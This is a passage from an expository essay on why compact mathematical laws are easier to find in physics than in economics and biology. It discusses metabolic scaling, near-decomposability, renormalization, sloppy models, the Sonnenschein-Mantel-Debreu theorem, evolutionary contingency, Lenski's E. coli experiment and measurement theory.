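Other historians were harsher. In *Economics as Social Physics*, Walker (1991) called Mirowski's theses untenable. In *Non-natural Social Science*, a volume of responses edited by de Marchi (1993), Albert Jolink accused Mirowski of circular reasoning, and Avi Cohen thought he had greatly overstated the claim that the missing conservation principle is a fatal flaw. Mirowski stands by his argument, and says in an interview with Hands (2025), in *JHET Interviews*, that Fisher and other founders, including William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras, all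 admitted in print what they were doing. This is good evidence of where the theory came from, but its origin doesn't determine whether it is right.

Heinrich's *The ongoing history of economic conservation laws* reviews conserved quantities that economists have derived in some of their models. Noether's theorem applies to many problems of finding the best path over time under unchanging rules, and some economic models are problems of this kind. But the rules of real economies change as they acquire new goods, technologies and laws. Mirowski's complaint is fair in the narrower sense that economists have nothing like energy, which people can measure in very different processes and always find in the same total amount.

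### Mice, elephants and approximate symmetry

Approximate symmetries may be enough for mathematics to succeed in a field, since some symmetries in physics are approximate too. Economics has a simple approximate symmetry. If all prices and incomes double, people can afford exactly what they could before, so they should buy the same things. This is roughly true, although workers tend to resent a pay cut more than an equal loss of purchasing power through inflation.

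The best-known candidate in biology relates an animal's mass M to its metabolic rate B, the energy it uses per day at rest:

B = B₀M^β

This is a symmetry of scale. Doubling the mass multiplies the metabolic rate by 2^β, whether one starts from a mouse or a horse.

An old argument gives β = 2/3. Animals lose heat through their surface, and an animal twice as long, wide and high as another has four times the surface and eight times the mass, so surface grows as mass^(2/3). *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* traces this idea to 1839 and to Max Rubner's measurements on dogs in 1883. In 1932 Max Kleiber fitted a line to 13 data points and got 0.74, which he rounded to 3/4. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) remarks that this rounding implied that a simple and universal explanation existed.

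In 1997, Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist proposed an explanation, based on the branching network of blood vessels, for why metabolic rate grows as the 3/4 power of body mass. In their model, the smallest vessels are the same size in every animal, so metabolic rate is proportional to their number, N. The total cross-section of the vessels stays the same at each branching, so it is proportional to N at every level of the network. The length of the main vessels grows as N^(1/3), like the side of a cube built from N blocks. The volume of blood therefore grows as N × N^(1/3), or N^(4/3). If blood is a fixed share of body mass M, then N, and with it metabolic rate, grows as M^(3/4).

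*Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* lists related patterns, such as heart rate falling roughly as M^(−1/4) and lifespan rising roughly as M^(1/4), where M is body mass. Multiplying the two cancels the mass, so mammals of all sizes should have about the same number of heartbeats in a lifetime. The number is around a billion for many species but more than two billion for humans.

An elephant weighs about 200,000 times as much as a mouse, so it should use about 3,400 times as much energy if the exponent is 2/3 and about 9,500 times as much if it is 3/4. Yet biologists still disagree about the exponent. *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling* cites studies that favour 2/3, studies that favour 3/4, and studies that find different exponents in different groups of animals. One problem is that valid measurements of resting metabolism are hard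 to get, especially for cold-blooded animals, as *Metabolic scaling* explains. According to *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026), surveys now cover more than twenty orders of magnitude in mass, but both the cause of Kleiber's law and its statistical validity remain in dispute. By comparison, physicists have confirmed the exponent 2 in the law of electric force to about 15 decimal places.

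Longo and Montévil conclude from the differences between groups that the 3/4 rule is not a stable symmetry. But the exponent may vary in a way that biologists can calculate. Marchesi (2026), in *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem*, derives

β = dα/(2d + α)

where d is the number of dimensions, normally three, and α describes how quickly the vessels narrow as they branch. In large animals the heartbeat travels through the arteries as a wave, which favours α = 2, and the formula then gives 3/4. In very small animals friction between the blood and the vessel walls matters more. This raises α, and Marchesi obtains an exponent of about 0.9 for small mammals and invertebrates, close to what biologists have measured. If this is right, 3/4 is the result for one kind of network, and biologists have to know how fluid moves through an animal before they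 can say how its metabolism depends on its size.

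## When can a theory ignore most of the detail?

To calculate how a liquid flows through a pipe, an engineer needs to know its density and viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing), but not the shape of its molecules. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* that these two numbers are enough to describe the flow of liquids with completely different molecules, as long as the lengths and times of interest are much larger than those of the molecules. This is an example of separation of scales, in which large-scale behaviour depends on only a few of the small-scale details. Symmetry restricts which laws are possible, but it doesn't explain why the liquid's other properties can be ignored.

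### Rooms and cubicles

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described one case in which a theory can ignore detail. He called a system nearly decomposable if it consists of groups whose members affect each other strongly but members of other groups only weakly. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles.

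Take two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each, at temperatures A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂. Suppose that each degree of difference between two cubicles in the same room changes their temperatures by 1 degree per hour, and that each degree of difference between cubicles in different rooms changes them by only ε = 0.005 degrees per hour. For the first cubicle,

dA₁/dt = (A₂ − A₁) + ε(B₁ − A₁) + ε(B₂ − A₁)

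and the other three equations have the same form. Subtracting the equation for A₂ from this one gives

d(A₁ − A₂)/dt = −(2 + 2ε)(A₁ − A₂)

Room B has disappeared from the equation, so the cubicles in room A even out as if the other room did not exist. Now let a and b be the average temperatures of the two rooms. Averaging the equations for A₁ and A₂ gives

da/dt = 2ε(b − a)

We can also ignore the individual cubicles, and room B affects room A only through its average temperature. Suppose the cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in room A and at 18 and 12 in room B. After three hours, the ten-degree difference inside room A has shrunk to about 0.02 degrees, while the room averages have only moved from 25 and 15 to 24.7 and 15.3. After ten days, the whole building is within a tenth of a degree of 20.

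Simon and the economist Albert Ando had proved that nearly decomposable systems in general behave approximately like this. Each group settles almost independently in the short run. Over the long run, the groups affect each other only through totals or averages, so one thermometer per room is enough.

Simon remarked that very few conceivable systems have this property, but that it is common in nature. The bonds inside a molecule are often eight to ten times as strong as the hydrogen bonds between molecules, so chemists can treat a molecule as a unit. Employees deal mostly with people in their own department. The price of a good depends mainly on a few other goods and on aggregates such as the average price level. Simon had to make an exception for consumers, because their spending connects most of the economy.

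Since Simon found examples in physics, biology and economics, near-decomposability cannot by itself explain why physics has more compact laws. It also reduces the number of variables without making different systems alike. For example, tracking the temperature in a building with a thousand rooms still takes a thousand thermometers, and a model of that building would have to change for one with different walls.

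### Averaging again and again

Some physical systems have no gap between strong and weak links, yet physicists can still describe them with very few numbers. They use a method called renormalization, which Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s from an idea of Leo Kadanoff's. Physicists group the parts of a system into small blocks and replace each block with one average part. They rescale the result so that the blocks look like the original parts, and work out which parameters would describe this coarser system. Then they repeat these steps many times to see which parameters grow and which shrink.

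Random motion is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose water molecules knock a grain of pollen along a line in independent random steps. The steps have an average v (the drift), a variance, and a skewness, which measures how lopsided they are. If we combine the steps in pairs, the average and the variance both double, so we divide all distances by √2 to restore the original variance. The drift is now 2v/√2, or √2 times what it was, and the skewness has fallen by a factor of √2. After ten rounds of pairing and rescaling, each step stands for 1,024 of the original ones, the drift has grown 32-fold and the skewness has shrunk 32-fold. Finer details of the steps shrink even faster. After many rounds, only the drift and the variance matter, and these two numbers define a bell curve.

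Magnets are harder to simplify. In the simplest theory, the Ising model, each atom on a grid points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. The atoms mostly align at low temperatures and point in random directions at high ones. Near the critical temperature between these, aligned patches of every size appear, from a few atoms to the whole sample, so physicists can't divide the atoms into separate groups. But they can replace each block of nine atoms with one that points the way most of the nine do, then look for the forces between atoms that would produce the new pattern.

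When they repeat this, the distance from the critical temperature, (T − T_c)/T_c, and the strength of any external magnetic field both grow. Parameters such as the extra forces between more distant atoms shrink. If the two growing parameters are exactly zero, the description eventually stops changing with further averaging. Physicists call this unchanging description a fixed point.

Materials that differ only in the parameters that shrink approach the same fixed point, so they obey the same equations on large scales. According to *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013), the Ising model near its critical temperature describes fluctuations in magnets, in a fluid near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, and in two liquids that are about to separate. As a fluid warms towards its critical temperature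 T_c, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks roughly as (T_c − T)^0.33. The magnetization of a magnet whose atoms can only point up or down shrinks with the same exponent. Moving eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves both. If the atoms can point in any direction, the exponent is slightly different because the symmetry is different.

Renormalization relies on symmetry. The same rule must hold at every point of the grid, and the coarser system must resemble the finer one. Transtrum and colleagues note that the networks of chemical reactions inside cells are hard to simplify because they lack such symmetries.

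### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Predictions can also be insensitive to detail in models that have no such symmetry. The physicist James Sethna and his colleagues, including Transtrum and Machta, call a model sloppy if its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on most others. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, introduce the idea with a sum of two exponentials. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two substances that decay at the unknown rates θ₁ and θ₂, and an instrument measures only how much is left of the two together:

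y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t)

If one rate is a little higher and the other a little lower, the total hardly changes. The Fisher information matrix makes this exact. If p(x|θ) is the probability of getting data x when the parameters are θ, the matrix has the entries

g_μν = average over x of (∂log p/∂θ_μ)(∂log p/∂θ_ν)

When the measurements have independent bell-shaped errors of size σ, this becomes

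g_μν = (1/σ²) Σ (∂y/∂θ_μ)(∂y/∂θ_ν)

where the sum runs over the times of measurement. Take true rates of 1 and 1.2 per hour, and measurements after one, two and three hours. The slopes are ∂y/∂θ = −t e^(−θt), and in units of 1/σ² the entries come out as g₁₁ = 0.231, g₂₂ = 0.130 and g₁₂ = g₂₁ = 0.172.

The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how strongly the predictions respond to changes in two combinations of the rates. The combination 0.8θ₁ + 0.6θ₂ has an eigenvalue of 0.360 and is called stiff, while 0.6θ₁ − 0.8θ₂ has an eigenvalue of only 0.0013 and is called sloppy. Moving the rates by 0.1 in the stiff direction, to 1.08 and 1.26, lowers the first reading from 0.669 to 0.623. Moving them equally far in the sloppy direction, to 1.06 and 1.12, raises it from 0.669 to only 0.673.

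If each reading has an error of 0.01, the three readings determine the stiff combination to within about 0.017 and the sloppy one to within about 0.28. Because 0.28 is more than the difference between the two rates, an experimenter could not tell whether the sample contains one substance or two, but could still predict very well how much will be left after two and a half hours. Determining the sloppy combination as precisely as the stiff one would take 280 times as many readings. For a similar model with 26 exponentials, Quinn and colleagues calculate that determining every combination would take more repetitions of the measurements than there are seconds in the age of the universe.

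*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division, metabolism and daily rhythms. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters, and all were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The eigenvalues were spread fairly evenly between these extremes, with no clear line between the parameter combinations that mattered and those that did not.

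One of the 17 models describes how rat cells respond to chemicals that stimulate growth. Kevin Brown and colleagues fitted its 48 parameters to only 68 data points. Every parameter remained uncertain by more than a factor of 50, yet the model made useful predictions about how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. Measuring the parameters one by one would have worked less well. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that a single imprecise value could ruin the predictions even when all the others were accurate. Transtrum and colleagues describe a later version of the model that fits the same data with 12 parameters instead of 48 and 6 equations instead of 29.

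Machta and colleagues applied the same analysis to two models that physicists already knew how to simplify. In the first, a particle on a line stays put or hops up to three places in either direction, with probabilities set by seven parameters. After one step, all seven are equally easy to measure. After many steps, the combinations that matter most are the rate at which particles appear or vanish, the drift, and the rate of spreading, which are the terms of the standard diffusion equation. The second was an Ising model with 13 parameters at its critical temperature. As Machta and colleagues observed fewer of the atoms, temperature and magnetic field remained easy to measure, while the other combinations became harder to measure. They concluded that theories in physics, like models in other sciences, work because a few combinations of parameters matter far more than the rest.

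This conclusion may be too strong. Quinn and colleagues, who include Machta, Transtrum and Sethna, later wrote that their explanations for sloppiness in physics and in biochemical models "seem completely different". Models of diffusion and magnets become sloppy because the observations are much coarser than the atoms or steps. Biochemical models can be sloppy without such a gap. When researchers set all the reaction rates in a sloppy network to one, so that no reaction was inherently faster than another, the model was still sloppy.

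Quinn and colleagues trace sloppiness in fitted models to smoothness instead. A few points on a smooth curve nearly determine the points in between, so a model that produces smooth curves can produce only a limited variety of them, however many parameters it has. If that is right, the sloppiness found in 17 biological models reveals less about cells than it seems to. Their account explains why rough models are useful in biology, but not why physicists can use the same law for different materials.

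### Adding up consumers

Economists also had reason to hope they could ignore most of the detail, because differences between people's tastes might cancel when one adds up what everyone in a market buys. In the standard theory, each person starts with some goods, sells them at market prices and buys the combination they like best that they can afford. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want minus the amount they own. Adding these amounts across people gives the market's excess demand z(p), where p is the list of prices. The market is in equilibrium when z(p) is zero for every good.

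Consumer theory restricts what one person can do. Someone who chooses tea when they could afford coffee should not choose coffee at other prices if they can still afford tea. But total demand in a market can break this rule even if everyone in the market obeys it, and very few other restrictions still hold once individual demands are added together. Doubling all prices still leaves demand unchanged, and the total value of excess demand (demand minus supply) is still zero, p·z(p) = 0, because people spend exactly what they earn.

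Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, proved a limited version of this result, and Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu extended it in 1974. Debreu showed that for any continuous function of prices with these two properties, there is a group of consumers, no more numerous than the goods, whose total excess demand equals that function wherever no price is too close to zero relative to the others. These consumers all have ordinary, consistent preferences. *Walrasian equilibria are almost always finite in number* (2025) notes that the result does not extend in the obvious way to all positive prices. Within the limit on prices, though, a market of perfectly rational people can have any finite number of equilibria.

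The reason is that a change in price also changes people's incomes. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (Toda and Walsh, 2024) gives an example with two people and two goods, called apples and pears here. Both people start with ten of each. The value of x pieces of one fruit is u(x) = x − x²/30, so each extra piece is worth less than the one before. One person multiplies this value by 0.9 for pears and 0.1 for apples, and the other does the reverse.

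If a pear costs one apple, the pear lover ends up with 14 pears and 6 apples, the apple lover ends up with 6 pears and 14 apples, and supply equals demand. But supply also equals demand if a pear costs about 3.25 apples. The pear lover then buys fewer pears and ends up with 11.5. The apple lover, who sells pears, can now get nearly as many apples as they want by selling only a few, and so keeps 8.5 pears instead of 6. The same reasoning with the fruits reversed gives a third equilibrium, at a price of about 0.31 apples. Knowing everyone's tastes and possessions is therefore not enough to predict the price in this market.

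Toda and Walsh concede this formula for u(x) is arguably pathological, because it implies that people become more afraid of risk as they get richer. But they also cite examples with three equilibria that use more standard formulas. Ackerman (1999), in *Still Dead After All These Years*, describes a proof by Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch that almost any pattern of total demand can arise even if everyone has the same preferences and only their incomes differ.

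Under stronger assumptions, the market behaves like a single consumer and has one equilibrium. This happens if everyone has the same preferences and divides their spending in the same proportions whether rich or poor, though neither condition is enough alone. People with different tastes can also behave like a single consumer if each spends in fixed proportions and everyone starts with the goods in the same proportions, because a change in prices then cannot make one person richer relative to another.

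A market without production also has only one equilibrium if a rise in the price of any good increases demand for every other good. When people value each good separately, this holds if −xu″(x)/u′(x), which measures how quickly extra units lose their value, is always below one. In the example with apples and pears, this measure is already two when a person has ten pieces of a fruit.

Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont hoped to show that the variety among real consumers makes total demand smooth and predictable. Ackerman objects that their proofs still needed arbitrary restrictions, and that a fashion could remove that variety by making consumers more alike. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that general equilibrium theory restricts how equilibrium prices can vary with individual incomes, so economists can test the theory if they have data on those incomes.

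The theorem shows that economists cannot derive a law of market demand just from the assumption that individuals are rational. They must also find out how tastes and possessions are distributed. This does not mean that real markets are chaotic. The pollen grain's steps are independent, so their peculiarities cancel. The peculiarities of consumers need not cancel, because consumers all respond to the same prices, and each price change makes some of them richer and others poorer.

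### Do the same combinations matter everywhere?

Biological models, like physical ones, often have a few combinations of parameters that matter much more than the rest. Physics may differ in that these combinations stay the same from one system to the next. An engineer who switches from water to oil changes the values of density and viscosity but keeps the equations. In the reduced model of rat cells, one of the 12 parameters combines seven constants specific to particular proteins in that network. A biologist who switches to the cell cycle of yeast can't use that parameter and needs a new model.

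The survey of 17 models does not directly test this explanation. It compared how widely the eigenvalues were spread, and the important combinations usually mixed many parameters that had no counterpart in the other models. A better test would be to reduce models of the same process in many species and see whether the same few combinations remain.

Researchers can already look for the important combinations of parameters one system at a time. *Numerical parameter space compression and its application to microtubule dynamic instability* (2018) does this for microtubules, protein fibres inside cells that alternately grow and shrink. As with Hodgkin and Huxley's equation, researchers can reuse the method in new cases but have to work out the numbers again for each one.

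Like Wilczek, Transtrum and colleagues wonder whether researchers simply chose subjects that suited them. Macroeconomics would be hopeless if everyone's breakfast had an important effect on each day's economic output and nobody could explain what people eat. They also consider whether evolution favoured systems that people can understand, since natural selection could hardly have produced a cell whose control system depended on hundreds of separately important parameters.

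## Do evolved systems resist general laws?

Nearly all organisms that use oxygen break down their food through the same eight chemical reactions, known as the Krebs cycle. The philosopher John Beatty argues that this pattern isn't a law of biology, although it looks like one. Chemistry guarantees that each reaction happens when the right substances and enzymes are present, but it doesn't guarantee that organisms make those enzymes. Organisms make them because natural selection favoured ancestors that did, and some bacteria have a shortcut that skips two of the steps.

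Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, extends this to all of biology. Beatty argues that any generalization about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes a contingent outcome of evolution, one that nothing in nature made necessary. In Beatty's example, no solid sphere of enriched uranium is 100 metres wide, because so much uranium would explode. There is probably no gold sphere of that size either, but nothing prevents one. Beatty thinks biological generalizations are like the one about gold, even when they have no exceptions.

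The Hardy-Weinberg rule is a harder case, because it looks like pure probability. But it assumes that each of a parent's two copies of a gene ends up in half of the eggs or sperm. Genes control this process too, and some get into more than half. If such genes had spread widely enough, the rule would have failed.

Beatty distinguishes two ways in which evolution can break the rules it produces. A trait that was once an advantage may become rare when conditions change. Populations that start out the same and face the same selection pressures may also evolve differently, because mutations arise at random and a problem may have several solutions. For example, according to Bergmann's rule, the races of a warm-blooded species tend to be larger in colder climates, since a large body has less surface for its mass and loses heat more slowly. But thicker fur and burrowing also save heat, so the rule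 has many exceptions.

Contingent rules can still be very stable. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code to translate DNA into proteins. Francis Crick called the code a frozen accident because changing it now would alter many proteins at once.

The biologist Ernst Mayr also regarded evolutionary biology as a historical science. In a 2000 essay, he called laws and experiments inappropriate for explaining past events. He argued that biologists should instead construct a historical narrative and check it against the evidence. Scientists had proposed that an epidemic, a change of climate or an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs, and only the impact fitted all the known facts. Mayr was right that no law of extinction settled the question, but geologists still relied on the laws of physics and chemistry to connect a thin layer of iridium in the rocks with an impact.

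### Laws that begin with "if"

In *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, Sober (1997) accepts that fair inheritance depends on past conditions. But he points out that there is then a second generalization, that if those conditions hold, fair inheritance will follow. Nothing suggests that this generalization is contingent too. If the same conditions can lead to several outcomes, it can give their probabilities.

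Sober's main example is a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. It concerns fitness, the expected reproductive success of an organism or gene variant in a given environment. The simplest version needs only a population of bacteria that contains several types. Type i makes up a fraction xᵢ of the population and grows at a constant rate rᵢ, and the average growth rate is r̄ = Σ xᵢrᵢ. A type's share rises if it grows faster than average:

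dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The average growth rate therefore changes at the rate

dr̄/dt = Σ rᵢxᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = Σ xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)²

The last step is valid because the weighted deviations from the average add up to zero. The result is the variance of the growth rates. If half the bacteria grow at a rate of 1.0 per hour and half at 1.2, the variance is 0.01, so the average starts at 1.1 per hour and initially rises by 0.01 per hour each hour. In sexual populations, only the variance due to the separate, additive effects of genes counts.

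Fisher's theorem applies to zebras, dandelions and bacteria, although their fitness has nothing physical in common. Sober regards it as a law because it describes how any population of the right kind changes. But it is a mathematical truth, so no experiment could refute it, and Sober agrees with Beatty that evolution has no empirical laws. They disagree partly about what the word "law" means.

Newton had both a rule for how forces change motion and a law that gives the force of gravity between any two masses. Fisher's theorem is like the rule without the law of gravity. It describes the effects of differences in fitness, but biologists have to find the causes of those differences separately for each organism and environment.

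Biologists often argue about how often a mechanism applies, and Beatty also takes this as a sign that they have no laws. Sober replies that physicists do the same when they ask whether air resistance matters for a falling feather. Geneticists who argue about whether chance or selection drives changes in DNA accept the same mathematics. Chance dominates when Ns is far below 1, where N is the effective population size and s is the advantage of the gene variant. An advantage of one in 100,000 hardly matters in a population of 1,000, but it matters in a population of ten million. The geneticists disagree about the values of N and s in nature.

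*Laws of biological design* offers a different kind of counterexample to Beatty. In the standard theory of spherical viruses, the shell consists of 60T protein units, where T = h² + hk + k² and h and k are whole numbers. A shell can have 60, 180, 240 or 420 units, for example, but not 360. The rule is compact and testable, although Beatty could reply that it comes from the geometry of fitting identical pieces into a closed shell. It also has exceptions, such as polyomaviruses, whose shells have 360 units.

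### Possibilities that nobody can list

Garte, Marshall and Kauffman (2025), in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences*, go further than Beatty. They argue that nobody can list in advance what evolution might produce, so no mathematical theory can deduce it. Their main example is an engine block, which has countless possible uses, from building an engine to cracking open a pineapple. Organisms also find new uses for what they have. For example, the heads of flatworms placed in a barium solution degenerate, but the worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium, which they do not encounter in the wild.

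Garte and colleagues present the argument as a proof. In set theory, two sets are identical if they have the same members. If nobody can list the uses of two objects, nobody can prove that the objects have the same uses. They conclude that set theory does not apply to uses, and that no theory built on sets can predict how living things will evolve.

This is not a convincing proof. The rule about identical sets does not require listing their members. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain all the decimals between 0 and 1, yet mathematicians routinely calculate with that set. Garte and colleagues add that uses, unlike decimals, have no natural order and cannot be deduced from one another. That makes them hard to put into equations, but it doesn't show that every mathematical theory of evolution must fail.

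The practical point is stronger, and it resembles Longo and Montévil's argument about variables that nobody can name in advance. The physicist Sara Walker objected that most possible uses will never matter to the future of life. Garte and colleagues replied that to predict every future step, a model would still have to identify the few uses that will matter.

But a law does not have to predict every step. Fisher's theorem involves only growth rates, and it holds whether a faster rate comes from a better enzyme or from something nobody has imagined. Garte and colleagues themselves accept that differential equations describe population growth and that probability works in genetics. If future inventions cannot be listed in advance, we cannot forecast particular ones or state laws that would have to specify them, but laws about quantities that all organisms share, such as growth rate, remain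 possible.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor to see how similarly they would evolve. Every day, a researcher moves a hundredth of each culture to fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. According to *The stagnation paradox*, the populations had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the experiment.

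The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can thaw an ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. Relative fitness, w, is the ratio of the two growth rates in this competition. Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two formulas to the average fitness after t generations, using data up to generation 50,000:

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The first is a hyperbola, which levels off at about 1.70. The second is a power law, which rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit. It gives 1.46 after 10,000 generations and 1.70 after 50,000. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both curves to data from only the first 20,000 generations, the power law accurately predicted the later generations, while the hyperbola's predictions were too low.

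*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested both formulas with more than 1,100 new competitions. From generation 50,000 to 60,000, beyond the data used for the fit, average fitness rose by 2.7 per cent, compared with predictions of 1.7 per cent from the power law and 0.5 per cent from the hyperbola. From generation 40,000 to 60,000 it rose by 5.1 per cent, compared with predictions of 3.9 and 1.3 per cent. The power law's predictions were somewhat too low, but much closer than those of the hyperbola, which has a limit.

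This short formula, with two adjustable numbers, predicted the course of evolution for thousands of generations without any information about the mutations. It may also apply elsewhere, since Wiser (2015) found the same kind of curve in Avida, a program in which pieces of computer code copy themselves, mutate and compete.

Even so, the curve's shape is weak evidence about its causes. Wiser and colleagues derived a power law from a model in which lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, and each new mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fitter. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that many models produce a similar slowing rise in fitness, including some in which mutations do not influence each other's effects.

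The formula also describes the average better than the individual populations. Three of the nine populations in the 2015 test had mutation rates about a hundred times higher than the ancestor's, and these were the three fittest. Another was at least 4 per cent less fit than all the rest, and improved the least. Even the ranking of the populations depends on how fitness is defined. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. The long-term trend stayed the same, but the ranking of the twelve populations changed at almost every time point.

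The best evidence for Beatty's side comes from the same flasks. The medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After 15 years, bacteria in one population evolved the ability to use it, and their descendants took over. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years this was still the only one of the twelve populations to have evolved citrate use. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski had restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population. Some of the new cultures evolved citrate use again, mostly those from later samples and never those from the original ancestor. This suggests that earlier mutations had made the change possible.

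The change is more common under some conditions. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues obtained citrate users within about 100 generations by exposing *E. coli* to long periods with little else to eat. So the twelve populations show how history affected the outcome in one environment, but not how improbable the outcome is in general. *Evolution*, an essay that defends the predictability of evolution, lists many cases in which unrelated lineages arrived at similar solutions, such as the rotating tails that bacteria and archaea use to swim. But knowing that a solution tends to recur doesn't let us calculate when it will appear.

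Lenski and colleagues had to leave the citrate users out of their test because the standard competition no longer measured their fitness properly. They also left out two other populations whose bacteria no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably. The power law succeeded in the populations where the measurement still worked, but it was not tested on the citrate users, which had evolved the most important innovation.

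### Does evolution produce separable parts?

Biologists would need general laws less if they could study an organism part by part. This requires modularity, a division into nearly independent parts like the insulated rooms in Simon's building. Engineers design such parts, but natural selection favors connections that help an organism survive now, even if they make its parts less independent.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) evolved simulated logic circuits for two goals. The first was to detect whether x differs from y and z also differs from w. The second was to detect whether the values differ in at least one of those pairs. The circuits usually became tangled when the goal stayed the same. When Kashtan and Alon kept switching between the goals, the circuits evolved a separate module for each comparison, and adapting to each switch required only a few changes to the connections between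 modules.

The simulation shows that changing goals can produce modules if the goals share sub-problems, but not that natural environments change this way. Merav Parter, Kashtan and Alon reported in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* that bacterial species from more variable habitats had more modular metabolisms. But a reanalysis with newer data, *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, did not confirm the connection. The targets also alternated in the host-parasite simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, but greater modularity did not evolve under any setting tested.

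In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that modules can evolve even when the goal stays the same, if selection penalises long connections. They evolved small networks with eight inputs, like an eye with eight pixels. The task was to detect whether there were objects on both the left and right sides. In half of the 100 runs, selection depended only on correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured shorter connections.

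Clune and colleagues measured modularity with Q, the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected if the same number of connections were placed at random. A network made of two equal halves with no connections between them has a Q of 0.5 for that division. After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs were in separate modules in 56 per cent of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it.

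The modular networks also adapted faster. When the task changed to detecting an object on either side, they typically needed 3 generations to solve it, compared with 65 for networks that had evolved without the connection cost. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) later found that connection costs can produce modules within modules.

These experiments were properly controlled, because the two sets of runs differed only in the connection cost. But the networks had at most 23 units, and the experimenters chose a task that divides in two. On a task that needed all eight inputs together, the cost still increased modularity, but less. There is good evidence of connection costs in brains and blood vessels, where long connections take material and energy. For networks of genes, Clune and colleagues could only suggest what the costs might be.

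### A chip with a known design

Even when a system has separable parts, researchers may fail to find them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Its design is known. One part fetches instructions, another decodes them, small memories called registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts. If the methods worked, they should have revealed something like this.

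Jonas and Kording had better data than any neuroscientist. They knew how all 3,510 transistors in the chip were connected, and could simulate it well enough to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although they are all physically the same type.

They then disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, because they do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that the other games did not need. A careless researcher might have concluded that some of these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

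Engineers designed the chip, so evolution did not cause the failure. The result shows that these methods can miss a modular design even with complete data and a perfect simulation. It does not show that brains have a similar design or that better experiments would fail. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. But biologists who find no separable parts in an organism cannot conclude from this alone that it has none, because the same methods missed the parts of a chip whose design students learn from textbooks.

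## What must be measurable before equations help?

Jonas and Kording could record the state of every transistor in their chip, and nobody doubts that voltage is a quantity. Psychologists who study intelligence and economists who study preferences can give people scores, but they have to find out what the scores mean before equations containing them are much use.

### Which arithmetic do the facts allow?

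The standard account of what such numbers mean is the representational theory of measurement, which the philosopher Patrick Suppes, the psychologist Duncan Luce and others developed from the 1950s on. In this theory, measuring means assigning numbers to things so that relations among the numbers match observable relations among the things. Luce and Suppes suggest in *Representational Measurement Theory* that this may be possible wherever people have a clear sense of "greater than".

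Length is the easiest case. We can see which of two rods is longer by putting them side by side, and we can add their lengths by putting them end to end. Only the unit is arbitrary. Converting inches to centimetres multiplies every length by 2.54, but a rod twice as long as another stays twice as long. Scales like this, including those for mass and duration, are called ratio scales.

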